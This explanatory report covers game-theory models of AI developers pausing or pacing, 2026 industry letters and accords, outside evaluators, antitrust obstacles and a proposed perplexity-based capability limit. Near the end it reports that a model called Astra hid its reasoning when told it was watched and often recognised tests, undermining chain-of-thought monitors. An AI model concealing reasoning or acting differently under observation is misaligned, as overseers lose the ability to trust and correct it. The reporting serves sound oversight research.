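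Stopping first beats racing forever if the average delay is below 15 time units, even though a race ends in disaster after one time unit on average. With an average delay of 15, the rival would see the stop before the disaster only about one time in sixteen, but that is enough because a joint stop is worth so much more than a race. With a hazard of 0.51, just above the gain from progress, the limit falls to about 5 time units.

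When developers can see each other's moves quickly, each is tempted to stop second, because it can get slightly ahead before it sees that its rival has stopped. A shorter delay makes this lead smaller, while every moment that both keep developing leaves both considerably worse off. The contest over who stops first should therefore be short.

Fudenberg and Koh prove this under a regularity condition. A rival's progress must always cost a developer at least some minimum share of its profits, and both that cost and the hazard must stay bounded. If news is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the threshold is at most of the order of the average delay, 1/ω. The required speed can be demanding. In the example, the proof applies only when the average delay is below about 0.05 time units, although any delay below 15 ensures that both developers eventually stop.

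### Why faster news can make things worse at first

The analysis so far assumes that each developer knows its rival would stop if stopping were in the rival's interest. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where the rival might be a "crazy" type, which never stops. A developer that thought the danger was imaginary would behave the same way. A developer's trust in its rival is the probability it assigns to the rival being willing to stop.

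Two developers that are willing to pause can both stop training on an agreed date, or one can stop first and count on the other to follow when it hears. Faster news helps a developer that stops first, but it can make the agreed date less likely to hold. A developer that doubts its rival can let the date pass and keep training until it hears that the rival has stopped. The danger from training continues while it waits, so waiting is less risky when news travels fast. Both developers may then decide to wait, in which case neither will stop.

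Suppose the odds of a willing rival are 0.09 to 1, a chance of about 8%, and take the other numbers from the example above. If the rival never stops, a developer that stops gets 0.74 instead of 1.18, a loss of 0.44. To offset this loss, it must gain at least 0.44/0.09, or about 4.8, when the rival is willing.

| Average delay | Gain from stopping on the date instead of checking | Gain from stopping first instead of racing | Result |
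|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.4 | 1.4 | A date can work, but nobody will go first |
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | Neither works, and both race forever |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.1 | Going first can work, but a date can't |

Cutting the delay from 3 to 1 removes the developers' only way to stop, and going first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below about 0.56.

More generally, there are three zones of trust when news is fairly slow. With low trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With medium trust, willing developers may stop together on a date or may race forever. With high trust, a willing developer does better by stopping first if the rival would otherwise keep racing, so two willing developers can't be certain to race forever. The chance that they do is at most the square of the ratio of the threshold odds to the actual odds. If the actual odds are twice the threshold, the limit is one in four.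 In the last row of the table, the odds are barely above the threshold, so the limit is 90%.

The 8% figure is a poor guide to how much trust real developers need, because the hazard in this example is twice the gain from progress. The more useful result is that a monitoring system that confirms each stop after a moderate delay could give developers a reason to wait for confirmation when they would otherwise have trusted a common date.

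This result depends on stops being permanent, which the pauses of 2026 were not. Fudenberg and Koh note that if developers can resume, the threshold no longer limits the race, and threats to resume can support either a longer race or an earlier stop. They also consider danger that persists after everyone has stopped, in which case a developer compares the gain from progress with how fast the hazard is growing. If it gains 3% a month and discounts the future by 1% a month, a hazard of 1% has to be rising by 0.06 percentage points a month before the developer will stop. If the hazard is 5%, it has to be rising by 0.18 points a month, because a developer in more danger has less future profit to protect.

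### Keeping pace with safety research

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each developer chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced developer's capability is at or below the safety level. Above that level there is a hazard, which continues during a pause until safety catches up. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, the same speed as safety.

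A developer's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Two cutoffs determine how the developers behave.

If two developers race instead of pacing, each moves faster by 1 − *g*, which raises its profit growth by (1 − *g*)(α − β). This increase is the lower cutoff for the hazard, and both developers prefer to race when the hazard is below it.

The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α. Suppose A is slightly ahead, with its capability exactly at the safety level, and B will race whatever A does. If A slows to speed *g*, both stay safe until B catches up. Since this doesn't slow B, A loses the full (1 − *g*)α in profit growth. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is greater than this loss.

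With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

| Hazard above the safety level | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, with no lasting joint pacing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing whatever happens |

(These regions are for strategies that depend only on the current levels of capability and safety. If the hazard rises with the distance above the safety level, the model uses the constant hazard that would make racing equally costly.)

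The middle region is a coordination game like the one between A and B at the start, and both players prefer the outcome in which they both pace. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If *g* rose to 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A hazard of 0.3, which is too low to support pacing at the current *g*, would then be high enough to rule out racing as an equilibrium.

### How long a lag can pacing survive?

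A developer's internal models are usually better than the ones it has released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals can't see the capability until it is deployed. Both developers keep pacing until they see a departure from it, then race forever. A developer that secretly speeds up therefore has time *L* before its rival reacts, and gains a lasting lead of (1 − *g*)*L*.

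Take the same values as before, a discount rate *r* of 3, and a constant hazard *h* above the safety level. For each unit of current profit, joint pacing is worth

1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4.

The value of speeding up has two parts, counted from the moment the extra capability is first deployed:

- Until the rival reacts, the developer's profits grow at α − β*g* = 1.5. After subtracting this growth from the discount rate and the hazard, their expected value today shrinks at rate *c* = 1.5 + *h*. This part is worth (1 − e^(−*cL*))/*c*.
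- Once both race, profits grow only at α − β = 1, so their value shrinks at rate *m* = 2 + *h*. The lead keeps them higher by a factor of e^(0.5*L*). This part is worth e^(0.5*L*) × e^(−*mL*)/*m*, which simplifies to e^(−*cL*)/*m* because *m* − 0.5 = *c*.

Together, they make speeding up worth

*B*(*L*) = 1/*c* − e^(−*cL*)(1/*c* − 1/*m*).

Pacing lasts only if this is no more than 0.4.

At a hazard of 0.9, 1/*c* is 1/2.4 = 0.4167 and 1/*m* is 1/2.9 = 0.3448. The condition is 0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4*L*) ≤ 0.4, so e^(−2.4*L*) must be at least 0.232. The longest lag that meets the condition is therefore about 0.61 time units.

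At a hazard of 0.6, 1/*c* is 1/2.1 = 0.4762 and 1/*m* is 1/2.6 = 0.3846. Then e^(−2.1*L*) must be at least 0.832, so the longest lag *L* is about 0.09.

Substituting the first result into the formula gives 0.4167 − 0.0718 × 0.232 = 0.400, as it should. With a lag of 0.3, speeding up would be worth only 0.382, while with a lag of 1 it would be worth 0.410 and pacing would fail. The formula also agrees with the two cutoffs. At a hazard of 0.5, 1/*m* is exactly 0.4, so any lag makes pacing fail. At a hazard of 1, 1/*c* is exactly 0.4, so speeding up is never better than pacing, however long the lag.

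| Hazard | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

These time units can't be converted consistently into months or years, so the calculation shows only how the tolerable lag changes with the danger. Profits in a joint race grow at a rate of 1 per unit. If that matched Anthropic's revenue growth of 45% in a quarter, a unit would be about eight months and 0.61 units about five months. But the discount rate is 3 per unit. If that matched a company that discounts the future by 20% a year, a unit would be 15 years and 0.61 units about nine years.

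When the danger is great, a developer that speeds up puts itself at so much risk that its rival can tolerate a long delay in seeing the move. When the danger is near the lower cutoff, even a short head start is tempting. Quick disclosure therefore matters most when the danger is moderate, which is also when developers may see the least need for it.

Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so a short lag does not guarantee pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting progress before deployment. More developers could then sustain pacing, but only if each expected the others to pace.

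In this model, the lag also delays profit and danger, so a hidden AI system is harmless until its developer deploys it. The Hugging Face incident, which happened during testing, shows that this isn't always true. If danger began during development, a developer that sped up would face the risk before earning anything, so it would have less to gain from speeding up. Developers could then probably sustain pacing with a longer lag.

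### How far the assumptions fit AI developers

In both papers, the two developers have the same profit formula and the same top speed, but unequal starting positions are still a problem. In the pacing equilibrium, a developer that is behind always races to catch up, so the leader has to give up its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader gets 0.3448 if it races from the start, but 0.3396 if it slows until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing. If safety has fallen too far behind, waiting for the rival to catch up would take too long and be too dangerous, so the leader races forever even though its rival would have been willing to pace.

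Differences in ability between rivals could make restraint easier or harder. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a leader and a laggard deciding whether to use a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. This suggests that a weak laggard may need less watching than one close behind the leader.

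The assumption that everyone knows the hazard is harder to defend. If B estimates the hazard as in the 3% example but A thinks it is half as high, A's threshold comes about seven months later. The danger depends on the most advanced technology, so B would not reduce it by stopping alone and continues until A is ready to stop. By then, on B's estimate, the chance that disaster has already struck is about 41%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also argues, without a model, that even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe and that the least cautious one may decide the outcome.

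Both papers also assume that a disaster ends every developer's profits. But a serious accident or an attack using AI might harm the public and leave the companies in business. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 but half of the possible disasters would cost the developers nothing. They would then act as if the hazard were 0.45, which is below the lower cutoff of 0.5, and pacing would be impossible. Fudenberg and Koh also note that developers that cared about harm to others would find pacing easier to sustain.

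Finally, this analysis assumes there are no outsiders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most were far from the frontier, but even a few capable ones could matter. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google halved their speed, a Chinese developer six and a half months behind would catch up in 13 months if it kept going at their original speed, although it might well slow down too. Pacing could still be useful with such an outsider, but the leaders could rely on each other alone only for a limited time.

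### When knowing more about a rival raises the risk

In other models, more information can be harmful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can improve their chances by skimping on safety. In this model, the danger increases as the teams know more about each other.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that learning about each other's capabilities can make states either more or less likely to cut back on safety. Suppose state B learns that state A is a year ahead. Skipping a two-week safety test won't help B win, and A has no need to skip its own. If B learns that A is only a week ahead, skipping the test could put B in front. A can foresee this and may skip its test as well.

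These results are about knowing how strong a rival is, while *Racing to Ruin* is about knowing whether it has stopped. A developer could in principle reveal that it has stopped a training run without revealing how good its models are. That would help a rival decide whether to stop too, without telling it how close the race is. Keeping capability private is harder with pacing, because rivals can check a promise to advance no faster than safety only by measuring capability.

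OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are close enough that the harmful effect is a real concern. But they already know a good deal about each other's strength from public tests of released models, and much less about each other's training schedules. Information about schedules is therefore likely to be more useful and less dangerous than more information about strength. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing promotes secrecy. If so, the delay in seeing a rival's move, which Fudenberg and Koh treat as fixed, could grow just as the race becomes more dangerous.

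### What experiments show about delays

The experiments so far are only loosely related to these models. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had pairs of AI agents play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds. The agents could change their choice every second, but each change took effect, and became visible to the other agent, only after a delay of up to 20 seconds.

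The agents cooperated less with delays of 5 and 10 seconds than with none. One agent took its partner's failure to retaliate as a sign of patience and exploited it, although the partner's response may just have been late. A developer in the deployment-lag model faces the same temptation, since it profits until its rival can react.

With delays of 15 and 20 seconds, cooperation partly recovered. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute this to slower retaliation, which meant the agents went through fewer cycles of exploiting each other. This is weak evidence that long delays are better than moderate ones. The researchers ran only ten trials for each delay and gave the agents very agreeable personalities, and a 20-second delay left little time for replies in a 60-second game.

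The paper also summarises an earlier experiment by Friedman and colleagues, in which people cooperated more when they could react to each other faster. It describes an earlier proof by Fudenberg and other co-authors that cooperation can survive delays in observation if players wait long enough before responding to what they see.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), by Domingos and Han, two players chose in each round between slow, safe development and fast, unsafe development, and saw each other's choice only after both had decided. The experiment did not vary this delay. Unsafe choices risked only the player's own winnings, so there was no shared disaster. Players' later choices were linked to their opponent's previous choice, their own first choice, and whether they were ahead.

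*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared these people with AI models playing the same game. In predicting unsafe choices, the opponent's previous move accounted for 48% of the total weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the players had the most weight, at 44%. These are associations, and the researchers call their findings exploratory.

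The result from human players gives some support to the idea behind Fudenberg and Koh's pacing agreement, that players respond to the last move they saw a rival make. It doesn't show how long people would keep cooperating if a rival's latest move stayed hidden.

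## Talks between rivals, the White House accord and competition law

Between July and October 2026, the leading developers said publicly several times that they should be able to slow down together. They signed a letter, endorsed an essay and joined a White House accord, but none of these set a date or a trigger for a slowdown. Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic provided the only new way to learn about a rival's timing. Competition law helps explain why the companies went no further, since agreeing on a date could expose them to lawsuits.

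In a June essay quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic said it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

### The July letter

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the letter calls for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause. Reece (2026) quotes its argument that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks.

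akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list saved that day, counts 1,134 signatories from frontier companies, 267 of them anonymous. Willison later counted 1,324. They included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, the chief scientist of Meta AI and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, it said it expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Without a measure of how fast is too fast, that expectation can't serve as a trigger for pacing.

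The signatories also disagreed about what they wanted. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) wrote that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere.

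Schulman thought the letter's main value was in making people aware that coordination was needed, and it probably did this. The letter made it common knowledge among rival companies that senior staff worried about racing, which the 2023 letter had not done.

### Nine hours in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September. It proposes three steps:

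1. Each frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The second step could include requirements that apply once a model reaches a certain capability. In an example from Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate would have to pass alignment checks before its developer trained it further or released it. Developers could also restrict the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei left the choice of limits to later negotiation.

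The Los Angeles Times reported that he ranked possible agreements for the third step from easiest to hardest: a ban on uses such as making biological weapons, testing before release, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and a general slowdown or pause.

His rivals replied the same day. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" at about 11 a.m. and Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. Demis Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but "the details need working through".

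By that evening, it was common knowledge that all four men favoured slower development. But nobody had proposed a time to start, so none of them could tell when the others might act. They may also have meant different things by pacing. Altman wrote that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" because safety work has significant costs. A company can slow down in this sense by doing the safety work, whatever its rivals do, but several companies would have to accept Amodei's limits on progress.

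David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their call was a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election-season ploy. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models eight days later, but after an incident at the company.

### What METR can see at Anthropic

Anthropic adopted the first step immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

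Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, has a narrow task and needs approval to publish.

METR can therefore check claims that outsiders previously had to take on trust, such as whether Anthropic has delayed a training run. It is less clear how much of what METR learns will reach rivals. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic treats information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. But a rival deciding whether to pause wouldn't need those details if METR published that Anthropic was keeping to its stated delay.

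An evaluator must also be able to publish promptly to reduce the detection lag. If METR reported every three months and Anthropic resumed training at a random time between reports, the news would take about 46 days on average to come out, twice as long as OpenAI took to announce its own restart in October. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers for timely publication, private interviews with staff and openness about limits on its access.

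Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators, which is a reason to doubt the evaluators' independence. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said that until the companies published firm terms, the audits were a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" measure.

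One evaluator can study several rivals at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. If METR had continuous access to all four companies, it could act much like the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett preferred in 2023 and confirm that they had all stopped training. But in October METR was the only evaluator with the highest level of access at Anthropic, and verifying a pause requires evidence from every participant.

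### Private talks and a public accord

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, revealed on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been discussing safety for several weeks. The talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety rather than an agreement to slow or halt development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

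"Several weeks" suggests the talks began in August, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both pausing some of their training. OpenAI could therefore have heard about Anthropic's pause before restarting its largest RL run on 28 August, although nothing indicates that the two companies discussed it.

The companies were also planning an industry standards body, according to Business Today. Altman reportedly told employees that the companies would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead. In July, OpenAI had hoped to contribute to government-led work.

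The government did bring the companies together two weeks later. On 29 September, President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The chief executive of Microsoft, Satya Nadella, and the founder of Amazon, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

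- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and stop it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord sets no date for putting these controls in place and no level of capability at which a company must stop. A 60-day deadline announced the same day belongs to a separate order for officials to define "super intelligence". The reports go to each company's own board, so the accord doesn't help rivals learn about each other's timing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. A company could meet all the accord's terms without telling anyone outside it whether it was training a new model.

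The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually become law. They could use those meetings to discuss a common date for a pause. But the accord isn't a law, so it gives them no obvious defence if a court decides that the discussion restrained competition. Trump called the accord "morally binding". In Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), the message to the companies was to press ahead and "police yourselves".

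### Why an agreement to pause may break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without considering the companies' reasons.

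Agreements to restrict output usually belong to the second group. If three oil companies agree to pump less, customers pay more, and a judge won't ask whether the companies meant well. A joint pause in training could look similar, because the companies would agree to develop less than they would under competition, and customers would wait longer for better models.

Four paying subscribers made this argument in a class action filed on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They claim that the replies to Amodei's essay completed an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They cite the July letter as an early sign of coordination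 but do not object to a company slowing down on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

The claim looks weak on the public facts, because four executives endorsed a direction but none of them promised to stop a particular activity or gave a date. A later agreement could be more vulnerable to such a suit. A public promise to stop on 1 March, for example, would give every developer the common knowledge it needs, but also give a plaintiff clear evidence.

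The companies could most easily defend a pause under the rule of reason. They could argue that its purpose is safety and that they would keep selling their existing models. But in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

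Felstead suggests that AI might be different, since a disaster would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the companies. A monitored pause that begins when a model fails a test would probably be easier to defend in court than a six-month pause fixed in advance, because the companies could point to a specific danger and resume once they had dealt with it.

### Four arrangements and their legal risk

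The four ways of organising a pause proposed in 2023 carry different risks under Section 1. The table follows Felstead's analysis.

| Arrangement | Is there an agreement between rivals? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | No, if each developer decides alone | Low |
| Contract | Yes | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs only with the auditor, but one developer's failed test stops the others | Between the two |
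| Law | No, the developers are obeying a legal duty | Very low |

Penalties for continuing, notices to rivals and inspections make a pause reliable, but they also make it legally risky because they would help prove in court that an agreement existed and what its terms were. An assurance contract would be especially easy to prove.

Legal risk also reduces each developer's payoff from a joint pause. If it reduced that payoff from 4 to 3.5, a developer would have to be 80% sure that its rival would pause, up from 67%, for pausing to be worthwhile. If it reduced the payoff to less than 3, each developer would do better by continuing even if it was certain that the other would pause.

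The damages alone might not be high. Suppose a three-month pause cost 50 million subscribers $1 a month each. The harm would be $150 million, which US antitrust law would triple to $450 million in damages, less than 3% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But the companies could also face years of litigation, further class actions and cases from individual states. Felstead thinks this prospect deters cooperation even where a court might eventually allow it.

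Felstead also argues that a pause by a single developer would achieve little. This may be too pessimistic if a rival follows soon enough, as in the earlier 12-month example. If the rival saw the pause and decided on its own to join, the two would have no contract and perhaps no agreement. They would have to be careful about what they said, because a public offer to pause if others do, followed by a public acceptance, begins to look like an agreement.

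### Telling a rival your dates

Developers probably face less antitrust risk when they share information about threats than when they share their schedules. In 2014, the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, stated that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They distinguished this from sharing details of prices, output or strategic plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers model vulnerabilities and incident reports similar to cyber threats, but treats sharing release timing and investment in training as riskier.

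OpenAI could warn Anthropic about a flaw that lets a model escape a test environment, and Anthropic could stop its own tests until it had checked for the same flaw. Anthropic would take a greater risk under competition law if it told OpenAI that its next pretraining run starts in January, but that is the information a rival most needs when deciding whether to pause.

An evaluator that works at several companies could create a similar problem. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that in recent cases about pricing software, two federal appeals courts focused on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. Those cases concerned prices, but METR would be wise not to pass Anthropic's unpublished schedule to OpenAI. Publishing the finding for everyone would be safer and would also create common knowledge.

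European competition law can apply even without a formal agreement. Mayer Brown reports that the European Commission, again discussing pricing algorithms, considers it enough to show concerted practices (coordinated conduct) or an exchange of information. European law can exempt an agreement that promotes technical progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, but a pause might not qualify, since it delays progress. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported in September that the chief believes competition reduces the dangers of AI, which is not encouraging for a coordinated pause. An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe.

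### Does anyone need a waiver?

In his essay, Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Lehane replied that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver to talk about safety. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to work on safety.

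The two companies may both be right, because they were discussing different activities. Talks about vulnerabilities and incidents are probably lawful already. Amodei was also writing about pacing, and said that some forms of coordination that would help with it "are legally challenging, and will require government support", in a passage quoted by Holland & Knight. Lehane was answering about the talks OpenAI was holding, which were apparently not about slowing down.

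The first official reaction was hostile. On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He gave this as his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He compared the combination to "moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed a structure for safety talks instead. That suspicion has some basis in the game, because three leading developers that agreed to slow down would also be relieved of pressure to compete with each other, whether or not the slowdown made anyone safer.

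The Justice Department was more open. Stanley Woodward, the official running its antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work, but offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. Mondaq reports that the department was considering new guidance. Companies can also describe a planned collaboration and ask the department in advance whether it would object. New guidance would fill a gap left in December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

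Guidance would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit, because it binds neither private plaintiffs nor the states. Only Congress could protect developers from both. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. By mid-September, the proposal had reportedly become part of the annual defence bill. As described, the exemption would cover a warning about a dangerous model, but not an agreement between developers to stop training on the same day.

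By October, the companies seemed to want more. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. In mid-November, lawyers were still debating whether a coordinated delay in releasing new capabilities needed special protection, a question the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put to its contributors.

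Congress could avoid the need for an exemption by requiring developers to stop when a model reaches a specified level of capability. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. A Senate proposal under negotiation in September would have required safeguards and given the government a role in testing, but it would not have required developers to stop.

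## The November 2026 proposals for waiting periods and a shared capability limit

In November 2026, two senior figures at rival companies each proposed a way to time restraints on AI development without setting calendar dates. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to stop at an agreed level of capability until safety research catches up. Dario Amodei wants developers to wait a fixed period before using each much stronger model to help build the next one.

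### What log-perplexity measures

Pachocki's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, relies on log-perplexity, a measure of how well a base model (one that has had pretraining but no later training) predicts text it has never seen. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or symbol). If it assigned probability *p* to the token that actually came next, it scores −ln *p*, so a probability of 50% scores 0.69 and 10% scores 2.3. Log-perplexity is the average score over all tokens, and a lower number means better predictions.

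OpenAI runs the test on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table combines the scores in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) with the abilities listed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. The third column shows the constant probability the model would have to give the correct token to get each score, assuming natural logarithms.

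| Model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability | Ability that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next window | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The gap between 0.76 and the start of the next window is 0.06, smaller than the 0.08 gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have known in advance which ability would appear at which score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next abilities. He also thinks AI could help produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", faster than monitoring is likely to improve.

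### A limit without a number

Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and would then set another limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out.

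Those monitors may already be failing. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says that OpenAI's Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Astra also recognised about half the time that it was being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that the model is safe.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. If developers chose 0.70, they would stop at the score where OpenAI expects new capabilities to appear. That forecast extrapolates from a few models, so a cautious limit would be higher, perhaps 0.72.

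The limit is above the capabilities of current models, so companies could commit to it while they all kept training, which the open letter of 2023 did not allow.

The milestone also needs a definition that outsiders can check, such as a requirement to catch 99 of 100 planted acts of sabotage, because anyone can claim to have built a successor to today's monitors. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, the first limit could hold for years, and developers would have to consider that when deciding whether to sign.

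### Can rivals compare their scores?

Developers split text into tokens in different ways, which can give equally good models different scores. Suppose developers A and B test their models on the same 100 words:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores for all tokens | 120 | 120 |
| Number of tokens | 150 | 180 |
| Score per token | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Score per word | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The models predict the passage equally well, but B spreads the same total over more tokens. A limit of 0.70 per token would stop B and let A continue. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic would be in B's position, since it uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. He adds that OpenAI employees quickly replied that Pachocki had made no specific proposal and that the difference was not hard to adjust for.

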